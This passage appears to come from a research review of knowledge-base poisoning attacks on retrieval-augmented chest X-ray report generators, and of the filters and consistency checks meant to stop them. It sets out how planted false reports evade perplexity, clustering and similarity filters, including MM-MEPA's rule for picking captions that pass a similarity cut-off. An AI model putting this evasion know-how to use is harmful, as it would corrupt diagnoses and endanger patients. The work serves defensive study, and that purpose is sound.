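The team also tested each of the attack's two parts separately. When they kept the altered images but restored the true reports, performance clearly recovered for every model. It also recovered when they kept the false reports but left the images unaltered, because the system then retrieved those pairs less reliably. MedThreatRAG lacks a control like the run with true reports. That run suggests that the false text causes most of the performance loss, and that the loss is not simply due to planted cases displacing better ones.

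### How large is the drop?

On IU X-ray, 84.94% is the untampered average over several retrievers, while 76.93% is the score under attack with CLIP alone. Scores vary widely between retrievers. With BGE-VL, GPT-5 scored 88.29% under the LIAR attack, which is higher than the untampered average. CLIP's untampered score was probably below that average, in which case the attack lowered it by less than the 8-point difference between 84.94% and 76.93%.

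The published numbers allow an estimate. Each query returned one pair, either planted or genuine, so the score under attack should be a weighted average:

score under attack = r × (score with a planted pair) + (1 − r) × (score with a genuine pair)

Here r is the retrieval success rate at 1, which was 32.56% for CLIP on IU X-ray. With GPT-5's scores, 76.93 = 0.3256 × 69.44 + 0.6744 × s, so s is about 80.5. On this estimate, the attack lowered factual consistency by 3 to 4 points overall, and by about 11 points where the system retrieved a planted pair.

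The study also reports untampered scores for SigLIP, another retriever, and they point to a similar loss. GPT-5 with SigLIP fell from 84.76% to 81.70% on IU X-ray, and from 54.90% to 48.96% on MIMIC-CXR. These scores also fit the formula almost exactly, with r at about 20% on IU X-ray and 22% on MIMIC-CXR for all five models. Such a close fit would be very unlikely if the team had generated and scored a complete set of reports under attack, so they probably calculated the overall scores from the other two.

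If so, the overall result depends heavily on the scores for queries that returned a planted pair. Yang and colleagues do not report how the same patients' reports scored with the untampered knowledge base. Patients whose X-rays lie near the centre of a group could be easier or harder to report on than others, which would change how much of the 11-point gap is due to the false text.

The test sets also seem to have been small. The untampered SigLIP scores are all whole multiples of 1/105 on IU X-ray and of 1/51 on MIMIC-CXR, which suggests about 105 and 51 verdicts. There may be even fewer reports, since three models judged each one. With 51 verdicts, a loss of 5.94 points is about three verdicts. But all five models scored lower with planted pairs on both datasets, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the direction of the effect.

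The language models that judge the reports can also introduce errors. Two volunteers with PhD-level medical training marked 100 generated reports to check the models' scores, and the two sets of marks correlated strongly (r = 0.85). This shows that the models' scores broadly match human judgments of which reports are good, but it is weaker evidence that the models detect when a mild finding has been changed to a moderate one, a change this attack often produces.

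The test is also artificial in that it retrieves only one pair. A system that retrieves three is more likely to include a planted pair, but the model then usually has genuine reports to compare it with. The main results do not show which effect is stronger. Newer models have also replaced those in the study, and a model that reads X-rays better might reject more of the false text. However, the planted pairs mostly got past simple filters, and two medical PhD candidates had trouble identifying the false texts, so a hospital could not count on noticing them beforehand.

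### Findings copied from other patients

Idoko and colleagues tested the effect of false evidence without an attacker. They had LLaVA-1.5 write reports on 100 chest X-ray studies under three conditions: with no retrieved reports, with the reports of the three most similar studies, and with reports chosen because their findings did not match the patient's. The similar reports doubled the F1 score for clinical findings, but the mismatched ones cut it to 0.043, about a fifth of the score without retrieval.

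The mismatched reports in this experiment are ordinary bad matches rather than conflict pairs, but the results are still a fair guide to what happens once a false report reaches the prompt. LLaVA-1.5 received only the reports' text, without the stored images, so it had no way to distinguish a true report about the wrong patient from a false report about a similar patient.

The team counted a finding as induced by retrieval if it appeared in the generated report and in a retrieved report but not in the radiologist's. With mismatched evidence, 98% of generated reports contained at least one such finding. With the most similar reports, 76% still did. Some of this overlap could be accidental, since three full reports mention many findings. To measure the accidental overlap, the team compared the reports LLaVA-1.5 had written without retrieval with the retrieved reports it had never received.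 The rate was 18%, so most of the overlap was due to retrieval.

Among the reports written with similar cases, 95% contained a run of at least eight words that was copied from a retrieved report and did not appear in the radiologist's, compared with none of the reports written without retrieval. The longest copied run in a report had a median length of 17 words and a maximum of 70. Some copied passages described other patients' findings, including the position of a catheter, a large goitre "as seen on prior CT" and an absent right breast.

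These errors occurred even though no one had tampered with the knowledge base, partly because the search was poor at distinguishing healthy patients from sick ones. For 24 of the 28 patients with no labelled disease, it retrieved at least one report of an abnormality. A false finding in a generated report is therefore not in itself a sign of an attack. The rate may be lower in a large hospital archive, because Idoko and colleagues searched only 400 stored studies.

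With mismatched reports, LLaVA-1.5 mostly added false findings. In 67 of the 100 studies, it made at least one unsupported claim with these reports but none without retrieval. The experiment is much less informative about the opposite error, in which a false report leads the model to omit a real finding. A conflict pair that denies a visible effusion would cause this error. LLaVA-1.5 missed most of the true findings under every condition, so false denials could cause few additional omissions.

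Other designs may copy less from the retrieved evidence. The system in *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* weighs the image against the retrieved evidence for each case. Physicians checked its reports on 22 outside examinations and found unsupported statements about medical devices in 7 cases, compared with 15 for a baseline system, and unsupported comparisons with earlier scans in 9 cases, compared with 20. Other unsupported statements remained common. The test did not include planted false reports.

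### Conflicts between text and image in general

A generator that has the patient's X-ray may or may not reject a false report, depending on how it handles disagreement between an image and a text. *When Image and Text Disagree* (Catapang, 2026) introduces CMC-Bench, a set of tests for how models handle this disagreement. Its 3,768 items are based on ChartQA, a collection of questions about charts, and MMMU, a collection of exam questions with images, and they do not test report writing.

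Each item comes with a retrieved image and a retrieved text, in one of four conditions:

- both support the correct answer;
- only the image supports it, and the text contradicts it;
- only the text supports it, and the image is wrong;
- neither supports it.

The case where only the image is right corresponds to a conflict pair with a genuine X-ray and a false report. Catapang also varied whether the disagreement was about a fact, a time, the identity of the thing in question or the level of detail.

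Four open vision-language models were between 17 and 46 percentage points less accurate when the text and image disagreed than when both were right. The models often favoured either text or images in general and did not reliably identify which source was right in a given case. Those that favoured text did especially badly when only the image was right.

They also failed in different ways. Qwen3-VL-4B declined to answer in 31.7% of the conflicts, while Gemma-3n-E2B gave an unsupported answer in 51.9%. Catapang argues that researchers should count these failures separately, which seems right for radiology too. If a system declines to comment on the pleura, a radiologist can fill the gap, but an unsupported "No pleural effusion" gives the radiologist a reason to look less carefully.

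Accuracy alone is a poor measure of which source a model prefers, because it also depends on how well the model can use each source. *Words or Vision* (2025) avoids this problem by using only questions that a model answers differently from the image alone and from the text alone. The researchers then give the model both sources and count how often its answer matches the image answer, the text answer or neither.

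Models do not always favor text over images. *Mixed Signals* (2025) found that they tended to follow the text on simple questions, but as the questions became more complex they shifted towards whichever source seemed easier, which was often the image. This may help explain why Ha and colleagues could attach false captions to genuine everyday pictures without reducing the number of correct answers, since details such as the color of the Eiffel Tower are easy to see. A chest X-ray is much harder to read than its report, so in medicine one would expect models to follow the text.

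### Medical models mostly follow the text

The evidence from chest X-rays fits this expectation. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,000 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, half normal and half showing exactly one of five conditions. Each model received an X-ray with clinical text and classified the patient as normal or abnormal. The team then replaced either the text or the image with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. The original diagnosis remained the correct answer in both cases, so a model that followed the text would do badly when the text changed and well when the image changed.

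| Input | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen2-VL | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching image and text | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Text from an opposite case | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Image from an opposite case | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Text only | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Image only | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

These scores are shares of correct answers, and guessing would give 0.50. Swapping the X-ray hardly changed the results, while swapping the text made every model do far worse than guessing. Medical training gave little protection. MedGemma 1.5, a model adapted to medicine, fell from 0.79 to 0.26 with the wrong text and to 0.74 with the wrong image. Adding an instruction to the prompt to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference.

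Restrepo and colleagues also report that changing the text made 62% of GPT-5's initially correct answers wrong, and 66% of Gemini 3 Pro's. These figures are too low to be consistent with the accuracies. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.18, so at least 78% of its correct answers must have become wrong. The team may have divided by all the cases instead of only the initially correct ones. The discrepancy does not affect the comparison between text and image.

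The last two rows of the table suggest why the models behave this way. GPT-5 did as well with the text alone as with both sources, and much worse with the image alone. Following the text is a good strategy for a model that reads X-rays poorly, as long as the text is true. LLaVA-1.5 did no better than chance when given only the image, so it is less surprising that it copied so freely from the retrieved reports in the experiments by Idoko and colleagues.

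*On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by much the same group, applied the swapping method to six open models, two of them adapted to medicine. It used eye scans as well as chest X-rays, and the text often had more influence than the image there too.

Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), in *MC-CXR*, used a harder task and newer models. A radiologist reviewed 240 chest X-ray cases and chose a true finding and a plausible false one for each. The models had to pick the true finding from 12 options, first from the image alone and then with extra material, such as the reason for the examination, an earlier report or a preliminary note. Each kind of text had a reliable version and a misleading one, which pointed to the false finding but left the other clinical details unchanged. The misleading earlier report is therefore similar to the text of a conflict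 pair.

Ten models first answered from the image alone. Misleading text then turned, on average, between 45.6% and 78.1% of their correct answers into wrong ones, depending on the kind of text. Misleading images, such as another patient's earlier X-ray or an arrow pointing to the wrong place, did the same to between 35.7% and 61.7%. Text and images differed more in how many of the new answers were the false finding they suggested, at 74.6% for text and 17.6% for images. Even reliable material sometimes changed a correct answer, so some of the switching is instability, but instability alone would not make the models choose the finding suggested by the text so often.

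GPT-5.5 picked the right finding in 30.4% of cases from the image alone. A reliable preliminary note raised this to 70.8%, and a misleading one lowered it to 10.8%. With a reliable earlier report the figure was 41.2%, and with a misleading one it was 15.4%. The gain from the reliable note is less impressive than it looks, because Lee and colleagues based that note on the radiologist's report of the same X-ray. The drop with the misleading note is more worrying, although GPT-5.5 gave only about 73 correct answers from the image alone, and some of those were probably guesses.

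Most of the text in both experiments appeared as the patient's own notes, which a doctor would also take seriously. A retrieved report describes someone else, so a model has less reason to rely on it. The tasks also forced a choice from a short list, whereas a model writing a report can hedge or leave a finding out.

Another test by Restrepo and colleagues suggests that labels and context can matter. They kept the correct text for the current X-ray and added up to five invented reports, dated 3 to 12 months earlier, whose conclusions were the opposite of the current diagnosis. Most concerned other parts of the body, but one was a contradictory chest X-ray report. With all five, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 0.86 to 0.84, while LLaVA-1.5's fell from 0.79 to 0.66. GPT-5 could largely ignore old or irrelevant text when it also had correct, current text. A report generation system usually has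 no such text, because its task is to write the report on the new X-ray.

*Diagnostic Performance of a Locally Deployed Vision Language Model* provides some evidence from a system with retrieval and another kind of scan. It tested whether the model could diagnose bone tumours from smartphone photographs of scans. The model sometimes followed the clinical history or retrieved text despite obvious signs of cancer, in one case a 13 cm soft-tissue mass. The photographs were deliberately poor, with glare and distortion, and the researchers did not repeat the test with clean images, so they could not tell whether the retrieved text, the poor photographs or the model itself caused the errors.

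## Why do ordinary filters let contradictory pairs through?

Ordinary filters flag stored pairs that are unusual in some measurable way, but a well-made conflict pair looks normal. Its report reads like other reports, its X-ray resembles most other chest X-rays, and its text and image are about the same subject. None of these filters tests whether the report's findings are true of the image. Yang and colleagues tried seven filters against M3Att, and with every filter a planted pair still reached the top five results for more than half of the queries.

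### Seven filters against M3Att

The table gives retrieval success rates in percent on IU X-ray, with CLIP as the retriever. A lower rate means a better filter.

| Filter | What it discards | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 32.56 | 60.69 | 75.87 |
| Image clustering | Images in very dense or very sparse groups | 30.88 | 57.89 | 72.94 |
| Text clustering | Reports in very dense or very sparse groups | 33.33 | 61.83 | 75.87 |
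| Similarity filter | Pairs whose image and text embeddings have low cosine similarity | 29.87 | 50.78 | 57.89 |
| Perplexity filter | Reports with improbable wording | 30.72 | 62.82 | 74.13 |
| Outlier detection | Retrieved items unlike the other retrieved items | 29.56 | 62.36 | 74.13 |
| High-score cut-off | Items with unusually high retrieval scores | 25.17 | 58.89 | 70.44 |
| Low-score cut-off | Items with low retrieval scores | 32.56 | 58.89 | 73.21 |

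The two clustering filters and the similarity filter clean the knowledge base before any search. The other four work at retrieval time. The similarity filter lowered the top-five rate by 18 points, far more than any other filter. The high-score cut-off lowered the top-result rate the most, by 7.4 points. None of the remaining five filters lowered a rate by more than 3 points.

Some rates rose after filtering. With the perplexity filter, for example, the top-three rate went from 60.69% to 62.82%. This can happen if a filter discards genuine pairs that ranked above the planted ones, but changes this small may also be due to chance.

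### Fluent text

A perplexity filter measures how predictable a text is. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and the filter combines these probabilities into one number:

perplexity = exp[ −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n ]

If every word in a report has a probability of 1/10, the report's perplexity is 10, and if the probability is 1/200, the perplexity is 200. A perplexity filter discards texts above some limit. This is a reasonable defence against text that an algorithm has assembled to score well in a search, because such text is often close to gibberish. It might well catch LIAR's optimized text, for example.

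M3Att uses a language model to rewrite genuine reports as false ones in the same style. The filter therefore finds nothing odd in them, and the top-five rate fell by less than 2 points.

A simple denial could be even harder to catch. "No pleural effusion" is so common in radiology reports that a language model trained on them should assign it a high probability, perhaps higher than the true sentence "Small left pleural effusion". An attacker who changes a finding to a denial may therefore lower the report's perplexity. A perplexity filter could even discard some genuine IU X-ray reports before the altered ones, because the genuine reports contain strings of X's.

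Text clustering groups reports by their embeddings. A very dense group may consist of mass-produced near-copies, and a very sparse one may contain text that doesn't belong in the collection. M3Att's reports fit neither description. They keep most of the original sentences, so their embeddings should stay close to those of ordinary reports. Text clustering left the top-five rate unchanged.

The details that M3Att changes also have little effect on many text embeddings. Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues (2026) tested this in *QureRadEmbed* with sets of three descriptions, where the encoder should place the first closer to a matching description than to one that differs in some detail. A general-purpose text encoder did so in 52.1% of cases when the difference was the size of a finding and in 66.1% when it was the side of the body, compared with 50% for guessing. After special training, the encoder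 averaged 99.6% over ten such details, although on synthetic descriptions. The weakness therefore comes partly from training, but a hospital that uses an off-the-shelf general-purpose encoder will have it.

### Planted images among normal ones

Image clustering, like text clustering, flags suspiciously dense groups, such as those formed when an attacker adds hundreds of near-identical X-rays. But genuine chest X-rays form dense groups too, and M3Att plants just one image near the centre of each. If a hospital discarded the whole group to remove that image, it would also lose all the ordinary cases around it.

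Yang and colleagues plotted the embeddings for three such groups, and the planted images lay in or right beside the dense cores. These plots are weak evidence by themselves, because reducing hundreds of dimensions to two can distort distances, but the retrieval rates in the table are consistent with them.

Outlier detection compares the top retrieved items with one another and discards any that differ from the rest, so it can miss a planted item that is closer to the genuine items than they are to each other. Suppose a search returns a planted image P and two genuine images, A and B, and the similarity is 0.95 between P and A, 0.94 between P and B, and 0.90 between A and B. The average similarity to the other two is 0.945 for P, 0.925 for A and 0.920 for B. The filter would discard B, which has the lowest average, and keep P.

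A low-score cut-off removes items that are barely relevant to the patient. It helps when the knowledge base has no good match, but an attacker who wants a pair retrieved will already have made it relevant. The cut-off left the top-result rate unchanged at 32.56% because the top result has the highest score.

The high-score cut-off makes more sense against M3Att, because an image tuned for retrieval may score suspiciously high. It removed almost a quarter of the attack's successes at the top position. But the most useful genuine cases also score high, so a hospital with a strict cut-off would lose the closest cases, which are the reason for using retrieval.

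An attacker can also evade any filter that examines only images by attaching a false report to a genuine, unaltered X-ray, which has no defect to detect. The system will retrieve such a pair less often than one with a tuned image, but it will still retrieve it whenever a similar patient arrives.

### Similarity and agreement

The similarity filter is the only one of the seven that compares an image with its own report, so only it could in principle detect a contradiction. But cosine similarity mostly measures whether an image and a text are about the same thing, so a report that contradicts its image can still pass.

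Suppose, for illustration, that each embedding has three numbers. The first is large for any medical scan, the second is positive for the chest and negative for other parts of the body, and the third is positive if the abnormality is present and negative if it is absent. An X-ray with a pleural effusion has the embedding (6, 6, 1).

| Report | Embedding | Cosine with the X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| "Pleural effusion" | (6, 6, 1) | 73/73 = 1.00 |
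| "No pleural effusion" | (6, 6, −1) | 71/73 = 0.97 |
| "Wrist fracture" | (6, −6, 1) | 1/73 = 0.01 |

A filter with a cut-off of 0.5 would discard the wrist report and keep the false denial. A cut-off of 0.98 would catch the denial, but real scores vary for harmless reasons, such as report length or scan quality, so a cut-off that strict would also discard many genuine pairs. The individual numbers in real embeddings don't have such clear meanings, and the example shows only that the presence or absence of a finding can be a small part of an embedding.

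A full report dilutes the contradiction further. Gao, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining*, point out that a report bundles many separate statements about the same few body parts, so a report on one patient is usually mostly true of another. They define a partial agreement score:

agreement = (statements in the report that are true of the image) / (all statements in the report)

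If an attacker reverses one of the ten statements in a correct report, the agreement is still 0.9. An honest but careless report might score lower. Gao and colleagues also define a strict version, which is 1 if every statement is true and 0 otherwise, so a conflict pair would score 0. But calculating either version requires information about what the report states and what the image shows, which cosine similarity does not provide.

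The usual training method makes the problem worse. It compares each image with a batch of reports and counts every report except the image's own as wrong, although many of the others are also true of the image. Suppose an X-ray is compared with a batch of 128 reports, and 8 of them, including its own, are true of it. An encoder that used only clinical findings could not distinguish the 8. It could give the X-ray's own report a probability of at most 1/8, so its loss on that X-ray could not fall below ln 8, about 2.08.

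Encoders can still lower the training loss by learning clues unrelated to the findings. Gao and colleagues give the report's wording, markers at the edge of the image and medical devices as examples. On MIMIC-CXR, they measured how often the model's heatmap pointed to the right place for an enlarged heart. The score fell from a peak of 0.394 to 0.213 by the end of training, even though the training loss was still falling. With very large batches, the model learned almost nothing.

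An encoder trained in this way may give a pair a high score because the style of the report suits the look of the image. Gao and colleagues propose counting every report that is true of an image as correct during training. They report better results in classifying and locating findings. Such an encoder also seems likely to make a better similarity filter, but these results don't test that.

### Negation in image-text encoders

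The toy example assumed that "effusion" and "no effusion" have almost the same embedding. Several studies support this assumption. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces NegBench, a set of 79,000 test items. In one task, an encoder has to choose the right description of a picture from four that differ in what they affirm or deny, so guessing would be correct 25% of the time. On everyday photographs, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the right answer affirmed something, but only 3% when it denied something.

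Most of the models often chose a sentence that denied an object plainly visible in the picture. For a picture of a dog, "This image does not include a dog" scored well because it mentions a dog. Pairing the report "No pleural effusion" with an X-ray that shows an effusion creates the same kind of mismatch. Larger encoders did no better, and neither did SigLIP, which Yang and colleagues also used as a retriever.

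The medical part of NegBench is a simple test on chest X-rays. The encoder first chooses between two conditions, lung opacity and atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), and then between "shows" and "does not show" lung opacity. BiomedCLIP's performance fell by 15.8% when the choice involved negation, and that of CONCH, another medical model, fell by 33.2%.

*Bi-MCQ* (Kim and Lee, 2026) provides the strongest evidence from chest X-rays. In its tests, three models designed for chest X-rays scored each image against the sentences "There is [disease]" and "There is no [disease]". AUC is the probability that an image for which the sentence is true scores higher than one for which it is false, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are the results on ChestXray14, a public collection with 14 disease labels.

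| Model | "There is [disease]" | "There is no [disease]" | Both sentences compared | "There is no [disease]", after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARZero | 0.811 | 0.429 | 0.773 | 0.836 |
| MedKLIP | 0.687 | 0.340 | 0.562 | 0.822 |
| KAD | 0.788 | 0.242 | 0.602 | 0.822 |

All three models did worse than guessing on the denials. KAD's AUC of 0.242 means that, for a randomly chosen healthy image and diseased image, the diseased one has about a 76% chance of scoring higher for the sentence that denies the disease. The name of the disease seems to affect the score more than the "no" does. A similarity filter built on such a model would tend to keep false denials and discard true ones. Other medical encoders may do better, and a single test sentence differs from a full report, but the result is a good reason to test an encoder on denials before relying on it.

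Comparing the scores of the two sentences helped all three models, though only CARZero came close to its score on the positive sentence. Retraining on questions that contrast affirmed and denied findings helped much more, but the gain did not always extend to images from other hospitals. On PadChest, a Spanish collection, the retrained CARZero scored 0.811 on denials, while MedKLIP and KAD scored 0.490 and 0.451, no better than guessing.

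In a smaller study, *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning*, Vu and Sheshappanavar (2025) used 99 phrases to search 70 chest X-rays, half of which showed an effusion. When a phrase ruled out an effusion, CheXagent's encoders often returned images that showed one. Retraining with opposite pairs of images and phrases improved accuracy on negated phrases by nearly 15% but slightly reduced it on positive ones. With so few images, the exact figure could easily change.

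Replacing the encoder with a model that reads and writes text does not necessarily solve the problem. *CXR-ContraBench* (2026) found that several medical models could identify an effusion among other conditions but often switched to "no pleural effusion" when that was added to the options. *NAST* (2026) gives an example in which medical models answered correctly when an option read "Aerated alveoli are seen" but not when it read "No pneumonia is seen", which means much the same here. Models can make mistakes even when comparing two texts. *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER* (2025) asked language models to rate the similarity of reports that differed by one negation. LLaMA 3.1, which did best overall, still tended to rate them as too similar.

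### What the similarity filter caught

The similarity filter still cut M3Att's top-five rate from 75.87% to 57.89%, preventing nearly a quarter of the successful retrievals. Yang and colleagues describe the rates under the similarity and clustering filters as largely unchanged, which is fair for clustering but not for the similarity filter. Even with the similarity filter, a planted pair reached the top five for 58% of patients, which would hardly satisfy a hospital.

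Yang and colleagues don't report how many genuine pairs the filter discarded, so it is impossible to say how good the filter was. Any filter can stop every planted pair if it discards enough. Suppose a knowledge base has 4,000 genuine pairs and 40 planted ones, and a filter catches 20 of the planted ones. If it also discards 5% of the genuine pairs, the hospital loses 200 of them, or ten for each planted pair removed, which might be acceptable. If it discards 40%, the hospital loses 1,600, and the reports may get worse for everyone.

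The filter may also have discarded some pairs because the X-rays had been altered, rather than because the reports were false. M3Att's alteration doesn't keep an image close to its own report, so the filter might have discarded some of the altered images even if their reports had been true. One could test this by running the filter on unaltered X-rays with false reports and on altered X-rays with true ones, and counting the discards in each set. The studies of negation suggest that the filter would discard few of the unaltered X-rays with false reports.

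The fall was much smaller for the top result, at 2.7 points. The filter may have mostly removed planted pairs that ranked fourth or fifth. Or it may have removed genuine pairs too, so some of the remaining planted ones moved up to first place.

An attacker who expects a similarity filter can design planted pairs to pass it. CMCI, the attack by Zuo and colleagues, includes a similarity term, which should help its planted pairs pass more easily than those from M3Att.

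### Captions chosen to pass the filter

One attack from outside medicine was designed with this filter in mind. Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, describe MM-MEPA, in which the attacker leaves a picture as it is and changes only its caption. This is close to the simplest kind of conflict pair, a genuine image with a false text. The attacker has a language model write a number of false captions for the picture and then solves a selection problem:

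choose the caption with the highest cos(question, caption), provided that cos(picture, caption) is at least a set minimum

The objective gets the caption retrieved for the chosen question, and the condition gets it past a similarity filter. An attacker can score candidate captions with a public encoder, so this doesn't require access to the system under attack.

Edemacu and Shokri compared how similar true and false captions were to their pictures, using four retrievers and two sets of everyday questions. The two distributions nearly coincided in every case, so no cut-off could have filtered out the false captions without discarding a large share of the true ones. They don't report detection rates, but with so much overlap the rates could not be good.

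Some of the overlap in scores is by design, because the attacker discarded captions that scored too low. The experiment also shows that false captions with normal scores are easy to find without changing the picture or using strange wording. For example, a caption that gives the wrong style of earrings for a singer still correctly describes a singer with earrings.

The false captions also reduced correct answers from 59.6% to 41.3% on 230 questions from MultimodalQA, with CLIP as the retriever and LLaVA as the generator. The system retrieved the planted caption for 40.4% of the questions. By contrast, in the control experiment by Ha and colleagues, false captions on genuine pictures did no measurable harm, although the system retrieved them about as often. The two experiments used different captions and question sets, which may explain the difference, but it would still be unwise to count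 on a correct picture to protect the answer.

MM-MEPA's reported success rate of up to 91% warrants more caution. Edemacu and Shokri count a success whenever the system's answer appears anywhere in the planted caption. With SigLIP on WebQA, they report successes for 25.4% of questions, but the system retrieved the planted caption for only 11.4%, so many of those answers must have matched the caption by coincidence. The 91% also comes from SigLIP, on MultimodalQA, where SigLIP found the right picture for only 15.2% of questions before the attack. The fall in correct answers is a better measure of the damage.

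Edemacu and Shokri suggest two directions for research on better defences. One is to compare parts of an image with parts of its text, which for chest X-rays would mean checking individual findings. The other is to run several retrievers and filter out items on which they disagree.

### Could a reader spot the false reports?

In one test, people also had trouble picking out planted reports. Yang and colleagues asked two volunteers, both PhD candidates in medicine, to find the planted texts in a pool of 200 that contained 2, 5, 10 or 20 of them. The average F1 was 0.087 with 2 planted texts (1% of the pool) and rose to 0.486 with 20.

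The description of the test refers only to texts, so the volunteers apparently did not see the X-rays. If so, they could not have found a contradiction between image and report. "The heart is mildly enlarged" is an ordinary sentence, and only the image can show whether it is true. The test therefore measures whether the rewriting left traces in the wording, and it provides little evidence about whether a radiologist with both the X-ray and the report would notice the error.

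The F1 of 0.087 also makes the volunteers look worse than they may have been. For a search like this one, F1 can be written as

F1 = 2 × (planted texts found) / (texts flagged + texts planted)

When very few texts are planted, even a low false-alarm rate can produce a low F1 score. If a reader finds 1 of the 2 planted texts and wrongly flags 20 of the 198 genuine ones, the F1 is 2/(21 + 2), or 0.087, the same as the reported score. This reader found half of the planted texts and cleared 90% of the genuine ones, so a reader with some ability to tell them apart can still score this low.

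A reader who always finds half of the planted texts and wrongly flags about 10% of the genuine ones would score higher as the number of planted texts rose, without getting any better at the task. The table compares the reported scores with those of this invented reader and with the scores for flagging every text.

| Planted texts out of 200 | Reported F1 | Reader of constant skill | Flagging everything |
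|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.231 | 0.184 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 0.370 | 0.292 | 0.095 |
| 20 | 0.486 | 0.415 | 0.182 |

Most of the rise in the reported scores would occur even if the volunteers' skill stayed the same. The volunteers also did clearly better than someone who flags everything, so the false texts could probably be distinguished from the genuine ones to some extent. But with two readers and, in the hardest version, two texts to find, one lucky or unlucky guess would change the result a great deal. Yang and colleagues do not report precision and recall separately, so readers can't tell whether the volunteers mostly missed planted texts or raised false alarms. A more useful test would give radiologists each report together with its X-ray.

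## How can software check a report against its image?

A consistency check tests whether the findings in a report agree with evidence from the image. Unlike a similarity filter, it has to identify the report's claim about each finding and what the image shows. Proposed checks get the image evidence from a classifier's scores, a model that locates each finding, a vision-language model that processes both the image and the report, or embeddings trained to separate opposite statements. Researchers designed most of these checks to catch mistakes by radiologists or report generators, not to detect planted pairs.

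### Scores from an image classifier

*Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) describes a two-stage checker called RAD-LINTER. In the first stage, an image classifier gives the X-ray a score for each of nine findings, such as effusion, pneumonia and an enlarged heart. In the second, a small language model receives the nine scores and the report as text, but not the image. It checks whether the report disagrees with the scores and, if so, on which finding and in what way.

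A score of 0.6 or more is high, and a score of 0.2 or less is low. The verdict on each finding depends on the score and on what the report states.

| What the report does | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Affirms the finding | Consistent | "Contradiction" |
| Mentions it as uncertain | "Hedging" | Consistent |
| Denies it | "Omission" | Consistent |
| Does not mention it | "Omission" | Consistent |

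Suppose an X-ray has an effusion score of 0.82 and the report states "No pleural effusion". RAD-LINTER should flag the conflict, under the slightly misleading label "omission". If the score were 0.55, it should flag nothing, because it never counts a score between the two cut-offs as a disagreement. The classifier scales its scores so that 0.5 is its own dividing line between present and absent, but a score of 0.82 does not mean an 82% chance of an effusion.

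### Groups of four pairs

The team first tested its approach on reports with inserted errors. A model that received only the report reached an F1 of 90.5 (out of 100), probably because the inserted errors left traces in the text. A good score on that test therefore did not show that a checker had compared the report with the image.

For the new test, Cheng and colleagues left the reports unchanged and varied the scores. Each group of four pairs combines two real reports with two real lists of scores from other patients. Only one of the reports affirms a certain finding, and the finding's score is high in one list and low in the other.

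| Report | High atelectasis score | Low atelectasis score |
|---|---|---|
| A: "No atelectasis" | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| B: "Atelectasis is present" | Consistent | Inconsistent |

A checker that reads only the reports must give the same answer for both pairs that contain report A, so it gets exactly one of them right. The same is true for report B, and for a checker that reads only the scores. Either checker therefore judges 50% of pairs correctly and never gets a whole group right. Both lists of scores agree with both reports on the other eight findings, so only the chosen finding can cause a disagreement.

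Cheng and colleagues compared RAD-LINTER with a set of keyword rules, giving both the same reports and scores. The rules search for the name of a finding, then for words of negation or doubt within 50 characters of it. The main test has 131 groups, made from reports to which two automatic labelling programs gave the same labels. A second test has 181 groups and does not require the labels to match.

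| Test | Measure | RAD-LINTER | Keyword rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Pairs correct | 98.5% | 80.5% |
| Main | Groups with all four correct | 94.4% | 56.5% |
| Second | Pairs correct | 93.4% | 75.3% |
| Second | Groups with all four correct | 81.4% | 47.0% |

The rules did just as well when the score was high but the report denied or left out the finding, getting 98.2% correct to RAD-LINTER's 97.4%. This category includes the simplest conflict pairs, so a hospital may not need a language model to catch a plain "No pleural effusion". However, the rules wrongly flagged 24.4% of the consistent pairs, while RAD-LINTER flagged 0.6%. The rules were also much weaker on uncertain wording and on findings that the report affirmed.

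A checker could still succeed without matching findings to scores, by noticing that the report affirms nothing while some score is high. Cheng and colleagues built a simple program that used broad clues like this. It correctly judged 94.0% of pairs in groups where report A affirmed nothing, but only 56.3% where report A affirmed some other finding. RAD-LINTER scored 98.3% on these harder groups, so it must have done more than use such clues. Before training, the same language model scored only 52.7% and flagged 210 of the 262 consistent pairs.

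### The limits of the RAD-LINTER test

The reference answers were all produced automatically, using rules to label each report and the cut-offs to turn those labels and the scores into a verdict. RAD-LINTER was trained on 1,816 examples labelled the same way, so the test measures how well it imitates the labelling rules. Those rules would score 100% if used as the checker. The test therefore doesn't show that language models are better than rules at reading reports in general.

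The keyword rules also define some findings differently from the labelling rules. For example, they count "opacity" as a mass and "consolidation" as pneumonia, and the labelling rules do not. Some of the 18-point gap may come from these differences rather than from better reading.

No clinician checked the answers, and the classifier may be wrong about the image. If it gives a healthy patient a high effusion score, the test counts RAD-LINTER as right for flagging a correct report. The classifier was also trained partly on the collection that supplied the test, so its scores may be less reliable on images from elsewhere.

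Reading a report correctly is not enough to establish what the image shows. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) found that labels taken from reports often differed from the labels radiologists gave the images. Its program, which predicts the image labels from the report text, had an average F1 0.14 higher than that of an ordinary report labeller.

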